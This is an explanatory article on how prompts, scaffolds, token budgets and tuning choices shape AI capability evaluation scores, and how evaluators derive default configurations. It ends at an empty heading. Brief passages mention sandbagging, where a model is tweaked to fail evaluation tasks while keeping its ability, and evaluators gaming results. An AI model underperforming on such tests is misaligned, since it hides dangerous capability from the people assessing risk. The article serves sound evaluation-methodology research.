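# Elicitation Settings in AI Capability Evaluations and Their Transfer Across Models

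## What an elicitation setting is and why it changes a model's score

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and outside organisations run them to check the developers' claims or track progress. A language model by itself only continues text, so to test whether it can repair a program or break into a server, someone has to write instructions for it, connect it to tools and decide how long it may keep working. This work, done after training to get a model to show what it can do, is called elicitation. A complete set of these choices is called a configuration, or elicitation setting, and a score always measures the model and the configuration together.

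### One agent task

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes a task called munge_data, in which the model must write a Python script that converts data from one layout to another. The model has to infer the conversion rules from a few example files. A skilled human needs about 56 minutes. Like the other tasks in the suite, munge_data consists of written instructions, some starter files and a scoring function, which is code that returns a number between 0 and 1.

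Most models in that study worked inside a simple scaffold, the program around a model that gives it context, runs its tool calls and controls when it stops. The scaffold sends the model the instructions and offers it two tools, Python and the Bash command line. The model reasons briefly and writes one command, then the scaffold runs the command and returns the output. These steps repeat until the model submits an answer or the run hits its usage limit. Researchers call this loop ReAct. Because the same model can solve a task in one run and fail it in another, Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and averaged the results.

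Nearly every step here depends on someone's decision. If the scaffold cuts off tool output after a few thousand characters, for instance, a conversion rule that appears only near the end of a long example file does not reach the model. The run may then fail for a reason that has little to do with programming ability.

### What goes into a configuration

The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts. It explains the situation and the format for commands, and it may also tell the model to plan, reason step by step or check its work. Prompts vary a lot in length. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models have much more elaborate prompts than METR's general scaffolds, including an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks. This instruction can help a model that loses track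 of its task, but it may only take up space if the model would have stayed on track anyway.

The prompt can also include examples of good behaviour, a practice called few-shot prompting. Examples matter most for a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions, because without one it may not issue a command at all. But a badly chosen example can lead a capable model to use a clumsy method.

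The details of how a model calls its tools affect its score more than which tools it has. When Kwa and colleagues ran davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, the scaffold expected commands between tags in angle brackets. The model wrote recognisable Bash commands in the wrong syntax, so the scaffold registered no command. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that the same attempted action can pass under one parser and fail under another, and that some scaffolds repair or retry a malformed call while others count it as a mistake.

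The scaffold also determines how the model chooses its next action. METR's Triframe, for example, has the model write one plan, then three commands based on the plan and three that are not. The model scores each of the six commands twice, from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. Kwa and colleagues used Triframe for OpenAI's o1, which seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from its environment. The scaffold also manages the model's memory. On a long task, the record of commands and outputs becomes too long for the model to read at once, so the scaffold must drop or summarise the oldest material, and the model can fail because an observation it needed is gone.

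Sampling settings control the randomness in the model's choice of words, mainly through a number called temperature. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports a comparison by the research institute Epoch AI in which popular testing libraries had default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0. One model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, ranged from 74 to 80 percent depending on the configuration. The libraries' prompts also differed, so temperature may not explain the whole range.

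Then there is the number of attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an evaluator makes n runs and c of them succeed, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. With 8 runs and 2 successes, pass@1 is 25 percent and pass@4 is about 79 percent, from exactly the same runs. Whether the higher figure means anything depends on whether someone can recognise the good attempt among the four. An attacker who tries four ways into a server will know which one worked. A person who asks for four legal opinions may not.

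Finally, the token budget caps how much text the model may read and write during a run (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the budget is too small, the model fails tasks it could otherwise solve. Kwa and colleagues found that every model they studied did better with more tokens, but that most levelled off far below the maximum budget. That point may have changed since. In the comments under *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a team member wrote that they had originally chosen a limit of 2 million tokens because it was high enough not to constrain the model, but that this choice was "possibly outdated by now". Evaluators also choose whether to tell the model its budget.

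Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that such choices arise at every stage of a test and make any two scores hard to compare.

### The elicitation gap

Suppose a model solves munge_data in two runs out of eight. The two successes show that it can do the task in that configuration, unless it had seen the solution during training or the scoring function accepted a wrong script. The six failures are much harder to interpret. The model may be unable to infer conversion rules reliably, or it may have run out of budget, issued a command that the parser missed, or needed one more sentence in the prompt to make it check its output. A score of zero is ambiguous in the same way, so it does not prove that the model can't do the task.

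The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could reach with a stated amount of further elicitation effort. The definition needs a stated amount because, with unlimited effort, an evaluator could write the solution into the prompt. Evaluators can't observe the gap directly; they can only try harder and see whether the score rises. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that the gap is small, but the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. Kwa and colleagues describe their results as "a reasonable lower bound". They spent two to three engineer-weeks each on eliciting o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while all the other models got the same scaffolding with minor changes at most.

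An evaluator can also estimate how much further elicitation would raise a model's score without doing all of it. METR (2024) proposed that evaluators start with very basic elicitation, look at the remaining failures and judge which would be easy to fix. But as METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* acknowledges, an evaluator who dismisses a real failure as spurious will overestimate the model's capabilities, so a score corrected this way is no longer a lower bound.

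Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that safety evaluations rest on core assumptions, one of which is adequate elicitation, and that nobody can yet justify many of these assumptions well. They want regulation to make developers state such assumptions openly and defend them.

### Comparing models and bounding risk

How much the gap matters depends on what the score is for. Zhu and colleagues imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same test. If both ran in the same configuration, the difference supports only the claim that the first model does better under that setup. If each ran in an agent that its own team had tuned, the scores compare two complete systems, and nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the models. A gap of ten points for both models doesn't affect their ranking under a shared setup, but a setup that suits only one of them can distort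 it.

Someone who wants to bound a risk asks whether the model could do something dangerous for a person who tries hard to make it. If elicitation falls equally short for two models, both scores are too low for this purpose. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes this point and adds that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. The relevant configuration is therefore one that the feared user could plausibly build, perhaps with a safety margin. The same model may need a common configuration for ranking it against other models and the strongest available one for assessing risk.

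### Early measurements

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (December 2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to compare many techniques on a single scale, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need an estimated C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20.

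Most of the techniques in the survey came out above 5, and many above 20. Some of them, Toolformer included, need additional training. These four mostly change how people run the model:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a language test; lower elsewhere | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
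| An agent scaffold (LATS) | more than 10 on HumanEval, a coding test | about 80 |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained verifier | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 |

AISI later spoke of improvements equivalent to using "between five and twenty times" the training compute, but many of the figures here are lower bounds, so the actual gains could exceed 20 times. The figures are also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took the numbers from other papers, many of which had introduced the technique in question. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

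In March 2024, METR published an experiment that compared a series of agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It tested them on 195 tasks that it hadn't used to develop the agents, with 500,000 tokens for each run. With METR's most basic scaffold, GPT-4 solved 5 percent of the tasks (±2) before any post-training, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, solved 30 percent (±6). METR puts the difference at 26 points, about as much as its best agent gained when it switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools, revised prompts and a reward model, a second model that picked the best of eight candidate actions at every step. Together, these changes raised the score to 38 percent, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

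METR took the result as tentative evidence that evaluators have little left to find once a developer has trained a model well. But it still expected substantial headroom, since it had tried only some of the obvious techniques and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service. The 26 points may be somewhat too high, because METR spent just a day or two on prompts for the raw model. METR also compared scaffolds, which is at least as relevant to choosing a setting. On the same model, two public agents, AutoGPT and a ready-made version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold. The ReAct version had performed very poorly until METR improved how it handled long outputs and commands that never finish.

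*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues in February 2025, reported a much larger difference. They ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects in which the model must write a fix that passes the project's tests. With a deliberately simple scaffold of two shells and a file editor, and at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run, the model solved about 33 percent. The best public agent known to use the same model had reached 62.2 percent. Pimpale and colleagues called these low and high elicitation. Because the high figure came from a public leaderboard, the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one factor. The best scaffolds on the leaderboard tended to use more computation per problem, and they often had knowledge of the benchmark built in, such as separate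 prompts for locating the bug and for writing tests. Some of the 29-point difference may therefore reflect tailoring to SWE-bench more than better programming in general.

All of these models are now far behind the frontier, and the benchmark is out of date too. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because some of the problems and solutions had appeared in models' training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

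The effect persists in newer models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five of them through three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file reading. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with ReAct, its worst. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct agent also used a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. On the easier questions, again excluding the spoiled runs, the gap for Opus 4.7 was only 3 points.

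### A new model and little time

An evaluator who followed this reasoning would build a new configuration for every model. The *Autonomy Evals Guide* calls its elicitation procedure labour-intensive, but expresses hope that a small, experienced team could complete it within a month. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR has limited capacity and may therefore publish measurements late or skip some releases. Evaluators cannot always fill these gaps later. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved to new software and a larger set of tasks, it re-measured only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available and others would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold.

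When a new model arrives and a report is due in two weeks, the evaluator reuses a setting that worked before. This takes little work, the setting's bugs are already known, and the new score is roughly comparable with the old ones. But AISI describes current elicitation methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks".

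## How evaluators develop a setting by hand

Any setting that evaluators reuse began with someone running a model on tasks, finding where it went wrong and changing something. METR set out a full procedure for this work in its guidelines for capability elicitation, published in March 2024. Evaluators can try almost anything on a set of development tasks, but the final score comes from a separate set of test tasks.

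METR wants that score to reflect what the model could do with a moderate amount of extra work, mostly because other people will have more time than the evaluator. For example, a thief could retrain a stolen model, and many users will try their own prompts after a release. A developer could also tweak a model so that it fails the particular tasks in an evaluation but keeps most of the underlying ability, which is harder to get away with when the evaluator is actively trying to make the model succeed.

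### Basic elicitation and the first failures

The evaluator starts by making sure the model follows instructions and uses tools, which may take some fine-tuning (further training on examples), and then gives it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and continue a task whose record has grown too long to read at once. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator runs them all and keeps the best, or runs a few and explains the choice, for example by pointing to their results on a relevant benchmark. METR adds a check that the new model isn't noticeably worse than the previous generation at basics such as using the tool format. If it is, the evaluator should suspect the setup first.

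Next, the evaluator runs the model on the development tasks, looks for the main causes of failure, and sorts them by how easily more effort would remove them.

| Kind of failure | Example | What to do on development tasks | What to do on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix exists and works on almost any task | The scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix or patch every one | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
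| Tradeoff: an easy fix exists for this task but may do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Improve the scaffold or train the model, or decide to patch | Patch only if that was the decision |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make an honest attempt to improve it | Leave it as a failure |

The evaluator repeats this until no spurious failures remain and they have done some work on the major kinds of failure. Because new kinds can keep appearing indefinitely, METR lets the evaluator stop after addressing the five most important.

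The evaluator can repair spurious failures even on the test tasks because, by definition, such repairs don't rely on knowledge of those particular tasks. For example, if the scaffold has cut off the instructions, restoring them would help on nearly any task. A special rule that makes the browsing tool display one awkward website does rely on such knowledge, so METR classes it as a tradeoff even though it looks like a bug fix.

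How an evaluator sorts failures can change the score greatly. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 50 test runs, and of the 30 failures, 6 are spurious, 9 are tradeoffs and 15 are real. The uncorrected score is 40 percent. It rises to 52 percent if the evaluator counts the spurious failures as successes, and to 70 percent if the tradeoffs count too. Counting a failed run as a success is the most generous permitted repair, because a model that refused a task might have failed it anyway. Rerunning the task takes more resources but settles whether the model would have failed.

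METR gives some tests for identifying a model's spurious habits. An attentive person with no knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake, and it should recur in the same direction. A model that always assumes a task is easier than it is has a bad habit that a little training may remove. If a model's estimates of how many tokens an approach will use are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, METR calls the failure real.

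These tests don't settle every case. Kwa and colleagues labelled 32 failed runs by o1 and classed 16 as premature abandonment, meaning that the model gave up partway or submitted a solution without checking it. METR's guidelines list an unchecked answer, submitted with plenty of budget left, as a spurious failure. But a model may also give up because the task is beyond it, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that o1's number may be high because the tasks it failed were harder. So half of the failures in this sample could be either spurious or real, even though the model had already received weeks of elicitation.

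Because so much depends on judgement, METR wants an outside reviewer to read the transcripts of failed test runs and confirm that the evaluator classified each failure correctly. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the total score significantly, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation. Large differences between runs on the same task, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may also point to a problem, such as ambiguous instructions or a scaffold that sometimes crashes. The evaluator should also try the whole procedure on a familiar model to check that it produces the expected score. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests that another team later test this declaration by trying to beat the score.

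When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as described. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Why tuning and scoring need different tasks

An evaluator who tunes a setting on some tasks and then reports the score on the same tasks will usually report too high a number, partly because of luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and with any of them the model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 40 tasks. If the evaluator runs every prompt once on all 40 tasks, the highest of the ten scores will average about 62 percent. On 40 new tasks of the same difficulty, the winning prompt will average about 50 percent, because the extra 12 points came from picking the highest of ten noisy scores.

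More runs shrink this error. With eight runs per task, the best prompt would score about 54 percent. But more runs don't correct the other cause of inflated scores, which is that the evaluator has learned about the tasks. Someone who has read 30 failed attempts at data conversion may add a line to the prompt telling the model to look for dates in an old format. The line consistently helps on those tasks but may be useless or distracting on others, which the evaluator can only find out by testing the prompt on new tasks.

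A setting that fits its development tasks too closely exaggerates what the model can do on tasks of that kind, and it may make the model do worse on other tasks than it would with a plainer setting. METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks as a warning sign, especially if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets. In that case, METR recommends running a less closely fitted agent on the test tasks to see whether the tuning lowered the score there. The scores can also differ because one set is harder, so the comparison works best when the evaluator has matched the sets for difficulty.

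Randomly splitting one pool of tasks into a development set and a test set may not separate the two enough. HCAST, the largest of the three task collections in the study by Kwa and colleagues, contains families of similar tasks, such as one that includes a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 crossword. If the small crossword is in the development set and the large one is in the test set, a hint written for the first will help with the second. Kwa and colleagues avoided this by developing their scaffolds on tasks from outside HCAST. For their shortest tasks, which take people less than a minute, they developed the example-based prompt on a separate suite, and the people who wrote the tasks didn't see any model's attempts while writing them.

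### AISI's protocol and the international guidance that followed

METR's guidelines describe how to work on one model. In July 2025, AISI published a protocol that focuses more on learning from many such experiments together. AISI's teams elicit models for tests of cyber capability, autonomy and criminal misuse, and its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising how they do so. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and the protocol covers both.

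The scientific side of the protocol starts with a baseline, the model's score in a plain configuration. If a model scores 60 percent with an elaborate scaffold, nobody can tell whether the scaffold helped without that baseline. The researchers also run a small pilot study, which can expose bugs and show how noisy the scores are before the expensive runs begin. They identify the type of analysis they are doing as well, because searching results for a promising prompt can easily be mistaken afterward for testing whether a particular prompt works.

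The protocol also covers data leakage, in which information about the scoring tasks gets into the setting, and differences between the tasks used for tuning and those used for testing. The craft side includes finding and fixing egregious failures, which overlap with METR's spurious failures. AISI had seen refusals and faulty tool use among the 6,390 transcripts it reviewed for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Researchers should also check that the model uses its tools properly and try the prompting techniques that could help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this list as norms that will change with experience, and it has set up a working group to maintain them.

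Finally, researchers report which techniques failed as well as which worked. AISI says it does this to avoid duplicated effort, but negative results also help anyone who later chooses a setting based on past experiments. If five teams try having several copies of a model debate each other, and only the one team that saw a gain publishes its result, the technique will look reliable even though it failed for the other four.

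The protocol doesn't solve the problem of transfer. AISI wrote it partly because, in its judgement, current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, which makes lessons from one experiment hard to apply to the next. AISI gave no figures to support this when it announced the protocol, so the judgement is an experienced team's opinion and doesn't show how large the losses are.

A year later, a network that brings together nine countries and the European Union published common guidance for organisations that test AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is mainly about question-and-answer tests, though much of it also applies to agents. It refers to AISI's protocol for a three-way split of the data:

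- an exploratory set of two to five items, on which the evaluator experiments freely and reads the answers;
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 percent of the items, for comparing prompts and other settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 percent, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is over.

The Network says that tuning on the data used for the final results is one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It also wants evaluators to record each change, why they made it and what effect it had, and to include the settings they discarded. Readers can then see whether a prompt was the first one tried or the best of fifty.

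The percentages suit large question sets better than agent tests. Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, has 40 tasks, so reserving a quarter for the final score leaves only 10. If a model solves about half of those, the standard error is 16 percentage points, too large to distinguish most models. The Network presents its figures as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tuning items usually matters more than their share. For a small suite, it may be better to tune on different tasks, as Kwa and colleagues did, and keep the whole suite for scoring.

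### Unequal effort

Careful tuning takes time, and evaluators rarely have the same amount for each model. Kwa and colleagues, for example, spent weeks on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet but little time on their other models. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran in the same basic scaffold as most of the others, so some of the work on it may have helped them too.

A small example shows how unequal effort can reverse a ranking. Suppose that with thorough elicitation a new model could reach 60 percent on some test and an older one 64. The evaluator tunes the new model for three weeks and gets it to 58. The older model runs in a leftover scaffold and scores 54. The report then puts the new model 4 points ahead, although it is really 4 points behind. In general,

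measured difference = true difference − (elicitation gap of the new model − elicitation gap of the old model).

Here that is −4 − (2 − 10) = +4. The error disappears only if the two gaps are equal. Equal working hours don't guarantee this, because one model may need more work than the other, and neither does a shared setup. METR ran five models on the same tasks in its old and new testing software. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old software, which METR took as evidence that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and prompts. On METR's newer set of tasks, the differences were very small.

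Unequal effort distorts a comparison more when the evaluator also tunes and scores on the same tasks. In the earlier example with 40 tasks, if two models are equally good and the choice of prompt makes no difference, an evaluator who tries ten prompts on the new model and one on the old would still find the new model ahead by about 12 points.

It can also distort a trend. Kwa and colleagues calculated from o1's result when models would handle tasks that take a person a month. The date would be only 0.6 years later if every model's measured task length were half as long, but 4.8 years later if task length took twice as long to double. A forecast like this therefore changes fairly little if the measurements fall short by the same proportion for all models. But if evaluators elicit each new generation more thoroughly than the last, progress will look faster than it is.

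Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows a less demanding way to allocate effort. Code World Model is an open-weight programming model, so anyone can download and run it. To find out whether releasing the model would add to the cyber, chemical and biological risks from open models already available, Meta compared it with Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b.

For each model, Meta started with the sampling settings that the developer recommended or had used in its own capability reports. It gave all four models the same high limit on output length, and ran common benchmarks on the three comparison models to check that its setup wasn't lowering their performance. Llama's default temperature is 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. Meta raised it to 1.0 for the hacking tests, where a model had ten attempts and needed only one success, so that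 the attempts would vary more.

Meta then tried a range of system prompts (standing instructions placed before the task) in each risk area and reported the highest performance. In biology, it compared six options on Code World Model, including the default prompt, no system prompt, an instruction to take a deep breath and a long description of a panel of three experts. The best and worst options differed by 3.5 to 5.1 points on each of four tests. Using no system prompt scored best or tied for best on three tests and beat the default on all four by 2 to 3.6 points, so a developer's recommended prompt may not produce the highest score.

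These four tests were also among those that Meta reported, so the selection could have inflated the scores. The effect is probably small, because Meta ran all its text-only chemistry and biology tests without a prompt instead of choosing the best-scoring option for each one. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, it reported 31.2 percent, although the deep-breath prompt had scored 34.0 percent in the comparison.

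The published comparison of six prompts covers only Code World Model, so that model appears to have had more prompt tuning than its rivals. This is the safer direction for Meta's purpose. Meta concluded that Code World Model was generally no more capable than the others, and extra tuning of it, or too little effort on its rivals, makes that conclusion harder to reach. In the hacking tests, for instance, gpt-oss-120b sometimes described how to solve a challenge without doing it, which Meta thought might be a soft refusal. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators would count that as a spurious failure and repair it. Even without the repair, gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 Cybench challenges and Code World Model solved 10.

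The hacking tests could also be the most sensitive to too little effort on the new model. All four models worked in a minimal ReAct agent with only Bash and Python, and Meta acknowledges that better tools might have revealed more ability. A difference of one challenge is small enough that the comparison could have changed if Code World Model had gained more from such tools than the others.

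## How past results are turned into one default configuration

A team that has tuned settings for a few models has a record of how each model performed under every configuration the team tried. It can use this record to choose the first configuration to run on the next model, which is often the only one it has time for. People who train conventional learning algorithms face the same choice. These algorithms have hyperparameters, settings that a person fixes before training (such as the maximum depth of a decision tree), and many users keep the default values because tuning takes time. According to *Rethinking Default Values* (Mantovani, Rossi and colleagues, 2020), researchers began in 2015 to derive such defaults from past experiments. Their definitions of a default need only small changes to fit elicitation.

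### The results table and the highest average

Let q(m, t, c) be the score of model m on task t under configuration c. The results table holds these scores for every combination that the team has run. If C is the team's collection of configurations and the table covers N pairs of a past model and a task, the simplest rule is

default = the c in C with the highest (1/N) × Σ q(m, t, c),

where the sum runs over the N pairs. Gijsbers, Pfisterer and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning for Symbolic Hyperparameter Defaults*, define a default in the same way, except that they average an expected error over past datasets and pick the lowest. They assume that if the number of datasets is large enough, a setting that did well on them will also do well on a new one. For each algorithm they had more than 100 datasets. An evaluator may have ten models, several of them from the same developer.

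Suppose a team has run two models, A and B, on two tasks under three configurations:

| Configuration | A, task 1 | A, task 2 | B, task 1 | B, task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| c2 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| c3 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 80 | 55 |

The default is c1 because it performs acceptably on both models, although it is never the best choice for either. If the team could tell in advance whether a new model resembled A or B, it would do better with c2 or c3.

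Real tables have missing scores, which can distort the average. If the team had run a fourth configuration only on its newest and strongest model, where it scored 75, that configuration would have the highest average even if c1 would have scored 85 on the same model. The usual fix is to average only over the task-model pairs for which every configuration has a score. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvoX*, which compares six scaffolds, including their own (also called EvoX), on six models and 132 tasks from five benchmarks. Of the 792 possible pairs, they kept the 691 for which all six scaffolds had a valid score.

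A default can also be a rule instead of a fixed value. Gijsbers and colleagues searched for formulas that set a hyperparameter from simple facts about the dataset. For the support vector machine, a common classifier with two main settings, the best fixed pair of values averaged 0.859 over 106 datasets, while the best pair with one value scaled to the data averaged 0.904. But on datasets left out of the search, the formula did not significantly outperform the best constant. Meta also followed a rule when it started each model in its tests with the sampling settings that the model's developer recommended.

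### Other targets than the average

A plain average gives the most influence to tasks whose scores vary widely. Suppose three configurations score 2, 9 and 10 on a hard hacking task and 80, 72 and 60 on an easier one. The first has the highest average, 41, although it solves almost nothing on the hard task. Gijsbers and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the scores on each dataset so that the worst result becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. The second configuration then has the highest average, about 0.74, against 0.5 for the other two. But as they acknowledge, rescaling discards the absolute level of the scores and the size of the differences. A task with scores between 50 and 52 then counts as much as one with scores from 10 to 90, even if the two-point spread is only noise.

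Average rank keeps only the order of the configurations on each pair. This makes it robust to a single extreme score, but a narrow win counts the same as a huge one. In the example with models A and B, all three configurations have an average rank of 2, so the rule gives no reason to prefer c1.

A cautious evaluator might prefer the configuration with the best worst case. This again selects c1, whose lowest score is 60, while the other two fall to 30. On real benchmarks, however, the lowest score usually comes from the hardest one, which then decides everything. It is often more sensible to look at the largest shortfall, meaning how far a configuration falls behind the best one on the same benchmark. The figures that Zhang and colleagues published for their three leading scaffolds show the difference:

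| Target | EvoX | Pi | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 691 pairs | 56.2 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Average rank on the five benchmarks, among six scaffolds (lower is better) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Lowest score on any benchmark | 27.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 |
| Largest shortfall on any benchmark (lower is better) | 4.2 | 5.6 | 5.4 |

EvoX wins on three of the four targets. Claude Code wins on the fourth, the lowest score, only because it did best on Harbor Index, a curated collection of agent tasks on which every scaffold scored below 32 percent. On the plain average, EvoX leads Pi by about 2 of the 691 pairs, so choosing between them on this basis would be nearly arbitrary.

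Evaluators can also give recent models more weight, since the next model will probably be more similar to them than to older models. If B is the newer model in the example, c3 overtakes c1 once B's scores count more than 1.5 times as much as A's. But the choice then depends on fewer models, and a quirk of the latest one can decide it.

### Splitting a new model's elicitation gap

Now a new model arrives, and the team runs it under c1. It scores 50. Had the team tried the other two configurations, it would have found 40 under c2 and 62 under c3. With some further work, it could also have built a fourth configuration, c4, under which the model scores 70. The elicitation gap for that amount of work is therefore 20 points, and it has two parts:

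gap = (best score in the collection − score under the default) + (reachable score − best score in the collection)

20 = (62 − 50) + (70 − 62) = 12 + 8.

The first part is the transfer loss, the points lost by using the default instead of the best configuration the team already has. Choosing that configuration would have recovered those 12 points without anyone writing a new prompt. No selection method can recover the other 8 points, because c4 is not in the collection and somebody has to invent it first.

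The split depends on which configurations are in the collection. If c4 had already been in the collection and the default were still c1, all 20 points would have been transfer loss. A team whose collection contains only c1 has no transfer loss, however badly c1 suits the new model. Low transfer loss is therefore reassuring only if the collection is varied and contains some strong configurations.

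*Tunability* (2018) defines a closely related measure for hyperparameters, which is the difference, on each dataset, between the error under the default and the error under the best possible setting. One number is enough for hyperparameters because researchers fix the range of each one in advance, and "best possible" means the best within those ranges. Prompts and scaffolds have no fixed range, so the evaluator also needs the second term. *Tunability* also suggests summarising the differences by their mean, median or quantiles. For a safety test, the upper quantiles may matter most, since one model could lose 25 points even when the average loss is only 3.

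The measured transfer loss also depends on whether the evaluator picks the best configuration for each task separately or one for all of a model's tasks. Picking separately gives a loss at least as large, because the comparison can then use a different configuration for each task. Both methods tend to overstate the loss when scores are noisy, since the highest of several scores is partly due to luck.

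To measure the transfer loss for a new model, the team would have to run its whole collection on that model, which is the work the default was supposed to save. So it has to estimate the loss from models it has already tested.

### Searching one factor at a time

So far the collection has been small enough to run in full, but the number of possible configurations grows quickly as choices are added. Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems*, count the combinations for a modest system of three cooperating agents. With five possible workflows, three tools that each of two agents may have or lack, and three budget levels for each of the three agents, there are 5 × 8² × 3³ = 8,640 combinations. A choice of 20 prompts raises the total to 172,800.

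No evaluator can run all of these, so a common shortcut is to change one factor at a time. The evaluator starts from the current setting, tries every alternative for one factor while holding the others fixed, and keeps the best. They then move on to the next factor, and stop only when no single change improves the score. In the system above, a full round requires only 43 new configurations. An evaluator who repairs one kind of failure at a time, as METR's guidelines describe, is doing something similar by hand.

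The shortcut fails when two changes help only in combination. Suppose a team considers a new prompt and a new scaffold and gets these scores:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 40 | 39 |
| New prompt | 38 | 60 |

The new prompt might tell the model to keep its plan in a notes file, which only the new scaffold shows it again later. The instruction wastes tokens in the old scaffold, and the model doesn't use the notes feature with the old prompt. The new prompt alone scores 38 and the new scaffold alone scores 39, so the search stops at the old configuration, which scores 40. Both changes together score 60, which is 23 points higher than if the two effects simply added up.

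Mantovani and colleagues warn of the same problem with hyperparameters, whose best values often depend on each other, as in the support vector machine. The problem also affects judgements about which factors are worth tuning. *Tunability* measures a hyperparameter's importance by how much the result improves when a researcher tunes it and leaves the others at their defaults. In the example, the prompt's importance is then zero, so a team that used only this measure would conclude that its prompt hardly matters. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) instead measures the loss when one hyperparameter stays at its default and the researcher tunes the others. By that measure the prompt is worth 20 points, because the best score with the old prompt is 40 and the best overall is 60.

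Evaluators can reduce the risk in three ways. They can treat factors that obviously interact, such as a prompt and the tools it refers to, as a single factor. They can also try changes in pairs. The system with 172,800 combinations allows 681 such double changes from any starting point, which requires many runs but is possible on a small set of tasks. Or they can start the search from several places. In the example, the only bad starting point is the old prompt with the old scaffold, but that is the current default, where most searches begin. From either of the mixed settings, an evaluator who compares both available changes will move straight to the combination that scores 60.

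It is hard to tell how much performance the shortcut loses. Taparia and colleagues compared it with a grid search, which systematically tries combinations, using the small open-weight model Qwen 2.5 7B. In their results table, the one-step-at-a-time search scores higher on all five benchmarks, including 78.2 percent against 74.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A complete grid search would do at least as well on the tasks used to choose the settings, so either the grid was partial or its chosen settings transferred less well to the test tasks. But the paper's text reports only 36.0 percent for the one-step search on GSM8K, so the comparison is inconclusive.

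### Testing a default on models that did not choose it

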